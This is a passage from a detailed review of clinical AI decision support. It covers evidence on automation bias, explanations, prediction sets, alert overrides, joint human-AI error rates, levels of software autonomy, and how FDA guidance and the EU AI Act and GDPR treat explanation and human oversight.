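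Radiologists who saw the model's reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked unaided, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. The 95% confidence interval for the 7.2-point difference runs from 0.3 to 14.2 points, so the true benefit could be trivial or large. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors.

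Their figures on what radiologists did with right and wrong advice give only limited support to this conclusion:

| Format of the advice | Cases with a right first answer, out of 20 | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 15 | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five diagnoses | 13 | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 16 | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges arise because Spitzer and colleagues separated cases where GPT-4's explanation was correct from those where it was not. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis, and both groups rejected far more of it than those who saw a list. The reasoning seems to have helped mainly by getting radiologists to accept correct advice.

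GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning, in 16 of 20 cases instead of 15. The extra correct answer could raise radiologists' accuracy by at most about 4.5 percentage points, if nine in ten followed it and none would have found the diagnosis otherwise. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the quality of the advice was the same in every format, radiologists were right 94% of the time with reasoning and 90% with a diagnosis alone, but the difference was not significant. They argue that this comparison leaves out the cases in which the advice mattered most. In a separate analysis that adjusted for the correctness of the advice, radiologists still did better with reasoning.

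The experiment is therefore decent evidence that written reasoning can improve diagnosis. It is poor evidence that reasoning helps doctors reject errors, and it had little statistical power to test this. The 23 radiologists who saw the reasoning were each shown only four wrong diagnoses, 92 in all, so the true difference from the diagnosis-only group could easily be ten points in either direction.

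### Overall accuracy and performance on similar cases

A doctor could instead see how reliable the tool is. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Wang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a controlled study of 272 people that compared five ways of describing an AI's performance. People made better decisions when they were told how the AI had done on earlier cases similar to the current one, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. Telling them its overall accuracy did not improve their decisions. The abstract doesn't say whether the participants were doctors, so we can't assume that doctors would respond the same way.

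There is good reason to expect this result whoever the participants were, because a doctor can use a local figure, but not an overall one, to judge which advice to doubt. Suppose a tool is correct for 90% of 60 ordinary patients and 60% of 30 complicated ones, and a doctor working alone is correct for 70% of both groups. The tool is correct for 80% of patients overall, which is better than the doctor, so if she knows only that figure she should always follow the tool. She will then be correct for 72 of the 90 patients. If she knows both local figures, she can follow the tool for the ordinary patients and rely on herself for the others, and she will be correct for 54 + 21 = 75.

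The doctor can make this gain without knowing how the tool works. Local figures therefore give some support to those who would accept a reliable black box, unless they would give the doctor only a single error rate. A conformal system's 90% coverage is also a single overall figure. Group-wise calibration is closer to what helped in the experiment, as is the method of Kaur and colleagues, which looks for cases where the model is likely to be overconfident. But both use local information to change the size of the prediction set, and the doctor may never see the local record.

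The participants who made better decisions did not report understanding the system better. Gurney and colleagues infer that people learn how far to rely on a tool through exposure rather than explanation. The result does not fully support this inference, because all five displays described performance and the study did not compare a local record with an explanation of the tool's reasoning.

A local record is also harder to produce than an overall one. If a hospital finds 20 past patients who resemble the current one and the tool was right for 14 of them, the observed rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%. A wider definition of "similar" would add patients, but they would be less like the current one. Vasopressor doses have no confirmed right answer, so the hospital could report only how past patients fared, and confounding could distort that record.

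A simpler option is to show how certain the model is about each case. Jackson and colleagues found only two studies of this. In one, by Knoery and colleagues, clinicians who read electrocardiograms with a certainty score made better diagnoses overall, but did worse when the score was high, perhaps because they stopped checking. Kaur and colleagues found that conformal sets miss the correct answer most often when the model is confident and wrong, so a high score could discourage checking in those cases. A record of past cases could counter this if it showed that the model had often been wrong about similar patients when it was just as confident.

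In the other study, by Prinster and colleagues, explanations helped experts when the AI was uncertain, but did not help other clinicians. This suggests that explanations and certainty scores may work best together, with experts using a low score as a cue to examine the explanation.

One study in the review found that clinicians trusted a system more after seeing its performance figures. This is an improvement only if they had trusted it too little before. Knowing a system's accuracy may also not be enough to settle a disagreement with it. In *Using Machine Learning to Predict the Duration of Atrial Fibrillation*, the researchers suspected that cardiologists tended to keep to their own judgement when it conflicted with the model's, and that recognising the model's higher accuracy might not have changed their decisions. The researchers offered this as an interpretation of a null result and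 did not test it directly.

### What a doctor can do with a prediction set

A prediction set gives the doctor a different kind of reliability information, because its size can vary from patient to patient. But Hullman and colleagues argue in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that the best way to use one is "underdefined". A set doesn't show how likely each of its members is, so the doctor has to come up with her own strategy.

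A septic patient's set might contain the lungs and the urinary tract, leaving the doctor to choose between two antibiotics. Drug A works for 95% of lung infections and 40% of urinary infections, and drug B works for 80% of either. If she wants to avoid the worst outcome within the set, she should choose B, because its success rate never falls below 80%. Choosing the drug most likely to work also requires the probability of each infection, which the set leaves out. If a lung infection is 90% likely and a urinary infection 10%, drug A works 89.5% of the time and is the better choice. If the probabilities are 60% and 40%, drug A works only 73% of the time, so B is better. Drug A becomes the better choice when the probability of a lung infection rises above about 73%.

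Hullman and colleagues cite a proof that prediction sets are optimal for a decision maker who wants the best worst-case outcome. Some doctors think this way about sepsis, where a missed infection can kill. Others would object that guarding against every listed possibility means broader antibiotics and more side effects for most patients. Calibrated probabilities, which match how often each diagnosis proves right, would let doctors weigh the risks themselves. But estimating accurate probabilities for many diagnoses can require an impractical amount of data, which is one reason designers use sets.

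A doctor may also have information that changes the chance that the system's set contains the true source of an infection. Suppose that, based on the system's data, the chances are 60% for the lungs, 30% for the urinary tract and 10% for a source outside the set. A urine test not included in that data then rules out the urinary tract. The chance that the source lies outside the set rises from 10% to 10/70, or about 14%, so the doctor would be wrong to conclude that the infection must be in the lungs because they are the only source left in the set. She should rely less on the original coverage as she eliminates more possibilities in the set.

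Spitzer and colleagues gave radiologists lists of five diagnoses, and the results point to a risk in how people might use sets. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists still chose it in most cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options creates an illusion of completeness, so people stop looking for anything else. The lists omitted the right diagnosis in 4 of the 20 cases.

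Unlike conformal sets, these lists had no guaranteed coverage and always contained five diagnoses, so their length did not show how uncertain GPT-4 was. They were also ranked, which may have drawn attention to the first item. A conformal set with one diagnosis for an easy case and four for a hard one might encourage more care. The comparison with the other formats is also imperfect, because GPT-4's first answer was wrong in seven cases when it wrote a list and in only four or five otherwise. Some of the additional mistakes may have been especially plausible.

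The way researchers score decisions could also put prediction sets at a disadvantage. Hullman and colleagues imagine a doctor who looks at a photograph of a patient's skin and correctly judges melanoma to be the most likely diagnosis, but the patient turns out to have psoriasis. A count of right answers would mark her decision as an error, although it was reasonable on the evidence. It would also treat an unnecessary referral and a missed cancer as equally bad. Most of the experiments Jackson and colleagues reviewed measured performance by accuracy. If a set containing melanoma and psoriasis led doctors to test more patients for melanoma, it might save lives without improving their accuracy.

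### The comparison still to be made

None of these experiments randomly assigned clinicians to see either an explanation, an overall error rate, a record on similar cases or a conformal set, with known right and wrong advice in every group. The skin-disease study comes closest, because its simplest display had a confidence score and the others added explanations. But a confidence score is the model's own estimate, and nobody has to check it against past cases before showing it. A hospital therefore can't use the study to decide whether to focus on explaining a tool or on measuring where it fails.

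Such a trial could begin with the source of infection in sepsis, since doctors can usually confirm it later. It would need many more cases with wrong advice than most experiments have used. If clinicians follow 30% of wrong advice with one display and 20% with another, researchers would need about 290 decisions on wrong advice per display for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each clinician saw 20 cases, five of them with wrong advice, the trial would need at least 58 clinicians per display, or 232 for all four. The true number would be higher because decisions by the same clinician tend to be similar. By comparison, Spitzer and colleagues had between 23 and 30 radiologists in each group.

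A good tool should also give wrong advice less often than in a quarter of cases. Participants who see errors at that rate may become warier than doctors on a ward, who could go a month without seeing an obvious mistake. Only two of the 45 studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues took place in real clinical settings, and only one followed how clinicians' use of a tool changed over time. None gave clinicians feedback on their performance with the tool.

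Feedback might matter more than any displayed explanation or reliability figure. A radiologist who learns each week which of the software's findings proved false can build her own record of where it fails. A doctor who follows advice to start a vasopressor sees whether her patient survives, but not what would have happened with more fluid. Even years of using the system might therefore not teach her when to overrule it.

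## Whether clinicians can act as the safeguard

A tool that meets a 5% error limit can still give wrong advice to one patient in 20, and an explanation that exposes the mistake helps only if someone acts on it. Both people who would accept a reliable black box and people who insist on interpretability therefore usually rely on doctors to catch the remaining errors. To catch one, a doctor must notice that something is wrong, have grounds for doubt independent of the tool, have time to check, and have the authority to refuse the recommendation. If doctors met each requirement 80% of the time, given that they had met the earlier ones, they would stop about 41% (0.8⁴) of the wrong recommendations.

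Automation bias can keep a clinician from catching a system's mistakes in two ways. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information against it, from errors of omission, in which she fails to act because the system did not prompt her. Giving more fluid to a visibly swollen patient because the system recommends it is an error of commission, and overlooking a failing kidney because no alert appeared is an error of omission. The experiments below mostly test errors of commission.

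### Noticing the error

Training in AI does not reliably protect doctors from bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

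Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Only three of the six cases in the flawed-advice group contained an error, so if the groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the cases with errors was about 28 points. But every participant could consult ChatGPT, so some of the gap may reflect help the control group got from good advice rather than harm from the errors.

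A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a warning. In it, 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with optional ChatGPT advice, which was again wrong in three. As the warning, one group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and coloured traffic light for each case. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Each rating was an average from three language models of different families. Such models should be good at spotting errors that a researcher has planted in another model's answer, but they may be much worse at spotting errors that all of them tend to make.

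Experience makes clinicians less likely to be misled by wrong suggestions, but not enough to make them a reliable safeguard. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

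Doctors did much better in a simulated intensive care unit. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, 38 physicians said they would stop 83% of unsafe sepsis recommendations. The figure rises to 92% if it includes cases where they asked for a senior opinion, assuming the senior doctor would have refused. But the unsafe doses were extreme, and the physicians also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations.

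Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, studied harder cases. They first checked a system's recommendations against the records of 6,928 patients. The advice improved on the original doctors' decisions overall but did significantly worse in complex cases. They then gave 228 American critical-care physicians six complex decisions. Those who saw simple recommendations chose the optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the advice. The researchers think the weak advice prompted physicians to reconsider their assessments. This is the best evidence that doctors can improve on a poor sepsis tool, but it depends on the researchers' definition of "optimal", and the physicians still missed the best treatment in over two fifths of decisions.

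### Having independent grounds for doubt

In the simulated unit, physicians had to commit to a dose before they saw the AI's, so they could recognise an extreme recommendation by comparing it with their own plan. Eye-tracking of half the participants fits this account. They looked at the AI's screen more often when its advice was unsafe, but they didn't look more at its explanations or go back to the patient's monitor and chart.

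Clinicians who form their own plan first are not always protected from a system's wrong advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology answer 16 questions each, first alone and then with a language model's answer and its cited sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In the 48 cases where the physician was right at first and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 31 times.

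The sources a tool cites are not an independent check on its answer, because the tool selects them. The physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought that none of the sources supported the model's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought that at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so harder questions may account for some of the difference.

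Regular use might also weaken the doctor's own judgement. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI software to mark polyps. After its introduction, the centres used the software on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before and 22.4% of the 648 after.

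The patients in the two periods differed, but the decline remained after adjustment for age and sex. The study was observational, so something else that changed over those months could still explain the decline. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change, so the endoscopists may have missed mainly the less dangerous growths.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline in Norway. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it. For inexperienced endoscopists, the rate was 31.9% before, 39.5% during and 36.3% after, but the rates before and after did not differ significantly.

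The two results are compatible because the Norwegian endoscopists had stopped using the software, while the Polish ones were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using the software. That would be reassuring about training but less so about the safeguard, because a doctor who has to catch a tool's errors is still using the tool.

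### Time and authority

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey of automation in aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people are especially likely to skip checking when their attention is stretched. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer more when advice is harder to verify. Both conditions apply to a clinician choosing a vasopressor dose at three in the morning. The physicians in the simulated sepsis unit had no time pressure and saw one patient at a time, so their 83% is probably higher than a busy unit would achieve.

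In the simulation, the actor playing the nurse tried up to three times to talk each physician out of one decision about an unsafe recommendation. Only two of the 38 physicians gave in and accepted the unsafe dose, and both were junior. Junior physicians asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for seniors. A hospital that relies on junior physicians to check a tool therefore needs a senior physician available to answer them. Without one, some of the errors counted in the 92% would reach patients.

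### Overrides and alert fatigue

Doctors dismiss most alerts from software, so they do not automatically accept its output. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of drug-interaction alerts, with a median of 87%. It also describes a hospital whose software produced 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers later judged 92% of these clinically insignificant, which left about four significant alerts per admission.

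*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how frequent false alarms can make overriding automatic, so that clinicians dismiss true alarms too. An override rate can't show whether this has happened. Suppose that eight of every 100 alerts matter and clinicians accept 13, an override rate of 87%. They might have accepted all eight important alerts and five others, which would be excellent judgement, or they might have accepted 13 at random and caught only about one of the eight.

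The reasons doctors give for overriding alerts are more informative. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts. In 283 cases they said they planned to repeat the measurement, in 188 to review the chart and in 179 to talk to the patient. These could be sensible responses or just ways to dismiss the alert, depending on whether the clinicians followed through. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* recommends that managers track response times, reasons and later safety events instead of a single override rate.

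A low error rate doesn't prevent alert fatigue. A warning system that is right for 95% of patients who will deteriorate and 95% of those who won't has an error rate of only 5%. But if 20 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate, it correctly flags 19 and wrongly flags 49, so 72% of its alerts are false. A hospital that wants doctors to take alerts seriously should limit the share of false alerts as well as the overall error rate.

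### The joint policy

When doctors accept some recommendations and reject others, the patients' treatment follows what Zhao calls a joint human–AI policy. A bound proved for the tool alone may not hold for this joint policy.

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 5% are wrong. Doctors reject 40% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones:

| | Wrong advice | Right advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
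| Accepted | 30 | 855 | 885 |
| Rejected | 20 | 95 | 115 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The doctors stop 20 errors and reject 95 correct recommendations. They are four times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a correct one, but 83% of the recommendations they reject are correct because the tool is right so often. Their review lowers the error rate from 5% of all recommendations to 3.4% of those they accept.

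Whether patients benefit depends on what the doctors do in the 115 cases where they reject the advice. If q is the share of those cases in which their own choice is right, the total number of errors is:

30 + 115 × (1 − q)

If the doctors are always right, 30 errors remain. If they are right 70% of the time, there are about 65, and the joint error rate is 6.5%, compared with 5% for the tool alone. They have to be right at least 83% of the time to match the tool. In sepsis the loss may be smaller than this suggests, since rejecting a good dose does no harm if the doctor replaces it with another acceptable one.

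In the dermatology study, the counts that Chanda and colleagues published imply that the model was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. Physicians were right in 82.6% with its help, well above their unaided 70.8%, but they would have done better by copying every answer. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials of doctors using language models, and in none of them did the combination automatically outperform the model alone. In the sepsis experiment, by contrast, physicians did far better than the advice they received. A hospital therefore cannot assume that adding a doctor makes a tool safer or less safe, and has to measure the effect.

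Some bounds withstand overrides better than others. Conformal policy learning limits the share of patients whom the policy harms by treating them. If doctors only ever withhold treatments that the policy recommends, that share can't rise, because they treat only patients whom the policy would have treated. It can rise if they also treat patients whom the policy would have left untreated. The guardian, which keeps a policy close to past records, withstands overrides less well. A doctor might accept the recommended vasopressor but give much more fluid than the system advised. The patient then receives a combination that the guardian has not approved, and four hours later may be in a state that the policy would never have produced.

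Zhao recommends that evaluations record how a system presents its advice, how doctors override it and how long they take. He also asks whether recommendations change the records used for future training. If they do, a system retrained on those records would partly learn from its own earlier advice.

### Dividing the cases

Designers can also have the software abstain, giving no advice when its uncertainty is too high, so that the doctor decides only the cases it handles badly. Suppose the tool above withholds its 200 least certain recommendations, which contain 30 of its 50 errors, a rate of 15%. The other 800 contain 20 errors, a rate of 2.5%. If the doctor follows the advice on those 800 and is wrong in 10% of the 200 cases she decides herself, the total falls from 50 errors to 40. If she is wrong in 20% of them, the total rises to 60.

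Abstention therefore helps only where the clinician does better than the tool, and the tool's uncertainty doesn't show where that is. A system that defers is meant to solve this by passing on the cases where its designers expect the clinician to do better. To design one, they need records of how well clinicians do without the tool. These records become scarce once everyone uses the tool, and they may become misleading if using it changes how clinicians perform without it, as seems to have happened in Poland. For vasopressor doses, the records don't show whose dose was right.

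Another design offers the doctor a set of acceptable treatments to choose from. A guarantee can hold whichever treatment the doctor picks, but only if it covers every treatment in the set. A 95% chance that the set contains the best treatment doesn't protect a patient whose doctor picks one of the others. It also isn't enough for each treatment to have a 95% chance of being acceptable, because with four treatments, the chance that all of them are acceptable could be as low as 80%.

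Giving physicians more freedom to choose can also lead to worse decisions. In the experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, physicians who received less prescriptive advice made the optimal choice in 42.9% of decisions, compared with 56.3% for those who received a simple recommendation. This doesn't rule out offering sets of options with a proven guarantee, but designers can't assume that leaving more of the reasoning to doctors improves it.

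### Reliability targets for ruling in and ruling out

*Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more complete division of work for yes-or-no diagnoses. In its framework, SA-ROC (Safety-Aware Receiver Operating Characteristic), clinicians first set two targets. These are the share of positive results that must be correct before anyone may act on them (the positive predictive value) and the share of negative results that must be correct (the negative predictive value).

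The framework then uses local cases with known diagnoses to find two cutoffs on the model's risk score. Above the upper cutoff, the model meets the target for ruling the disease in, and software can escalate the case by itself. Below the lower cutoff, the model meets the target for ruling the disease out, and software can lower the case's priority. Cases in between fall in the Gray Zone, and a human expert must review them. Stricter targets enlarge the Gray Zone, so experts have more cases to review.

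Kim and colleagues applied this to two mammography systems that American regulators had cleared. The first was more accurate by the usual measure, with an AUC of 0.928 against 0.882. But when they allowed no cancers among the cases ruled out, the first system could rule out only 167 cases (16.7%), while the second could rule out 290 (29.0%). A hospital that wanted to spare its radiologists the clearest cases would do better with the second system, despite its lower AUC.

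The framework avoids the joint-policy problem in the zones where software acts alone, because no doctor accepts or rejects its output there. It also sends doctors the cases where their attention is more likely to matter, although radiologists struggled with the Gray Zone too. Radiologists were least accurate on the cases that the software most confidently ruled out, because they flagged many healthy women as suspicious, so having a doctor review those cases would mostly have added false alarms.

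Even if the cutoff had been fixed in advance, finding no cancers among 290 cases would mean the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1%. Choosing the cutoff to fit the same cases would make the result look better than it is. Negative predictive value also depends on how common the disease is. If five women in 1,000 have cancer, a program that declared everyone healthy would be right 99.5% of the time and meet a 99% target while missing every cancer. The hospital should therefore also limit the share of cancers the program misses.

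SA-ROC could help decide which patients with suspected infection need urgent review, but it can't set a vasopressor dose, because choosing a dose is not a yes-or-no diagnosis.

### When software prepares or carries out the treatment

The doctor's task changes again as software moves from giving advice to acting on it. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose a scale with five levels, from A0 to A4. A level applies to a particular task and action within a hospital's workflow, not to a whole product, so one system could be at A1 for vasopressors and A3 for ordering a repeat lactate test. Applied to sepsis, the scale might look like this:

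| Level | What the software might do | What remains for the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Show the trend in blood pressure | Interpret it and decide |
| A1, advisory decision support | Recommend a low-dose vasopressor | Judge the advice and write the order |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepare the order for her to approve | Check the order before releasing it |
| A3, bounded delegated action | Adjust the dose within fixed limits | Set the limits, monitor and intervene |
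| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Manage the treatment and adapt its plan | Supervise the system as a whole |

At A1, the patient gets no vasopressor unless the doctor acts. At A2, she still has to approve the prepared order, and Liu and Liu require her authorisation to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. But approving may take one click, while disagreeing means writing a new order. Doctors could approve prepared orders out of the same habit that leads them to dismiss alerts, and just as quickly. A hospital could check for this by timing approvals, or by asking the doctor to enter her own dose before she sees the software's, as in the simulated sepsis unit.

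At A3, the software acts without the clinician's approval for each case, so it is no longer decision support in the usual sense, and she can't catch a wrong dose before the patient receives it. The automatic zones of SA-ROC work this way. Because no one accepts or rejects individual recommendations, a statistical bound applies more directly to what patients receive, but patients are also directly exposed when it fails. A system that can return "No Solution Found" also needs a safe default at this level and a way to call someone, because suddenly stopping a vasopressor infusion can be dangerous.

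Liu and Liu propose that hospitals record what each system may do and under what conditions, link that authority to evidence from the site where the system is used, and downgrade or suspend it when the conditions no longer hold. They regard greater autonomy as optional, and A1 or A2 may remain the right level. Downgrading from A3 to A1 returns the decision to a doctor who may not have chosen a dose herself for months. A hospital that relies on her as the fallback would have to keep her skills current, for example by having her treat some patients without the system.

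## What regulators require of explanation and oversight

A law that leaves treatment decisions to doctors needs some way to tell whether a doctor is deciding or only approving a machine's decision. American and European lawmakers both treat the clinician as the decision maker if she can examine the software's advice and refuse it, even though experiments suggest that such reviews often fail. In the United States, software may escape regulation as a medical device if clinicians can review its advice, whereas in the European Union the software is regulated, and that regulation requires makers and hospitals to make oversight possible.

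### The American exemption

In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, sets out its reading of the exemption in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software has to meet four conditions:

- **Inputs.** It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns such as an electrocardiogram trace.
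- **Information.** It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a diagnosis, a laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
- **Recommendation.** It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- **Independent review.** It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation herself, so that she does not rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

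Because the statute refers to what the software is intended to do, a tool could meet the review condition even if most doctors accepted its advice without looking at the basis for it. However, the FDA notes that some developers may need usability tests to show that their design works.

Software that fails a condition of the exemption is still legal, but it counts as a device, and the FDA can require its maker to show that it is safe and effective before selling it. Makers can in effect choose between showing doctors the basis for the advice and submitting the product to the FDA. Someone who shares London's view should prefer FDA review in principle, though few of the AI devices the FDA has cleared have been tested on patient outcomes.

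To satisfy the review condition, the FDA recommends that makers identify the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. The description should cover the data and the results of validation studies, so that a doctor can judge whether they apply to her patients. Each recommendation should also come with relevant facts about the patient, along with a note of any missing or unexpected data. The FDA adds that seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient helps a doctor.

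None of this requires an interpretable model. The FDA accepts a summary of the general approach, such as statistical modelling or machine learning, and it makes the same recommendations for simple and complex software. Makers can also depart from these recommendations if their alternative enables independent review.

Two of the FDA's examples show what separates exempt software from a device. One program ranks chemotherapy drugs using a database of clinical studies. It gives the doctor the full reports and identifies the studies that best match her patient, so it can qualify for the exemption. Another program ranks depression treatments in much the same way but does neither, so it is a device.

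### What changed in January 2026

The FDA's previous guidance, from September 2022, was stricter about software that gives a single answer. According to JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, the FDA reasoned that people are more likely to accept a single answer uncritically than an item from a list.

In the 6 January 2026 version of its guidance, the FDA still holds that software giving a specific diagnosis or treatment fails the recommendation condition. But it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three conditions. One example is a program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotic use. The FDA also removed the warning about single answers from its discussion of automation bias.

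This leniency is an enforcement policy, so the FDA could withdraw it without a change in the law. It also depends on the maker being right that there is only one appropriate option. If the maker is wrong, the doctor sees a single answer and no list of alternatives.

Law firms have described the treatment of urgent decisions differently, partly because the FDA's own text was inconsistent for three weeks. The 2022 guidance used the recommendation condition to exclude software for time-critical decisions from the exemption, as Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* reported at the time. The FDA removed most of that language on 6 January, but an article in the National Law Review pointed out that at least one line remained. The FDA reissued the guidance on 29 January to delete the leftover references.

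The FDA now considers urgency under the review condition instead. Software for a "critical, time-sensitive task or decision" does not meet that condition in the FDA's view, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the software's recommendation. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a March presentation by two FDA officials, confirmed that urgency remains a consideration under this condition.

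Makers of urgent tools have therefore gained very little. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the overall approach to these tools is unchanged, and notes that the FDA still has not said when a decision counts as time-critical. The examples indicate that the FDA would be lenient towards a program that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events, but not towards one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

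The FDA singles out urgent decisions because, it says, automation bias grows when people have no time to consider other information. It cites only one 2004 conference paper for this. The claim is plausible, but lack of time is not the only cause. The AI-trained physicians in Pakistan had over 12 minutes per case, and those who received flawed advice still did worse.

### The European AI Act

The main duties in the European Union's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because Annex III lists their use, such as credit scoring or the triage of emergency patients, and others because they fall under the product laws in Annex I, which include the law on medical devices. A sepsis recommender would normally fall under Annex I if it is a medical device that an outside body has to assess. The Act calls the system's maker the provider and the hospital using it the deployer.

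The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the provider to make a system transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, how it was measured, and which foreseeable circumstances could change it. They must also describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable", which leaves room for systems that explain little.

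The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to enable the people who oversee a system to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and remain aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of the Act's explicit mention of the bias. The awareness requirement is modest, since a provider could meet it with a warning on the screen, and doctors who know about automation bias can still have it.

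According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, hospitals have their own duties to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The oversight duty comes closer than Article 14 to what clinicians asked for in interviews. A hospital would probably not meet that duty if it left a junior doctor to use a sepsis system at night with no senior colleague to call.

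Patients get less from the Act. The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to a clear explanation of a decision that significantly affects them, including the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, but only for systems listed in Annex III. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them has the same limit, according to the text of Article 26 published by activeMind.legal. A patient whom triage software placed at the back of the queue might therefore have a right to an explanation, while a patient in intensive care whose vasopressor dose came from a medical device would not have one under Article 86.

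*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions. A description of the AI system's role might not enable the pneumonia patient with asthma to challenge a decision unless it showed how her asthma had affected the model's output.

Hospitals do not yet have to comply with any of these high-risk rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The law firm CMS gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

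The duties on medical devices may also shrink before then, because the Omnibus allows the European Commission to limit an AI Act requirement where product law already gives equivalent protection. Machinery received a full exemption from direct application of the Act. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced*, written before the final text, medical devices did not receive this exemption, so their makers will probably have to comply with both the Act and product law.

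### Data protection and automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to hospitals. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are narrower for decisions that use health data. If a doctor reviews the software's advice and makes her own decision, Article 22 does not apply.

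In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder to rely on token human involvement in automated decisions. A German credit agency had calculated a score that a bank used to decide on a loan, and the agency argued that the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a sepsis recommendation might count as the decision in a unit where doctors approve nearly every one within seconds. But the case was about credit, and a court might see a doctor at the bedside differently from a bank that receives a score.

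A second judgment, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, followed in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that giving her a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be sufficient.

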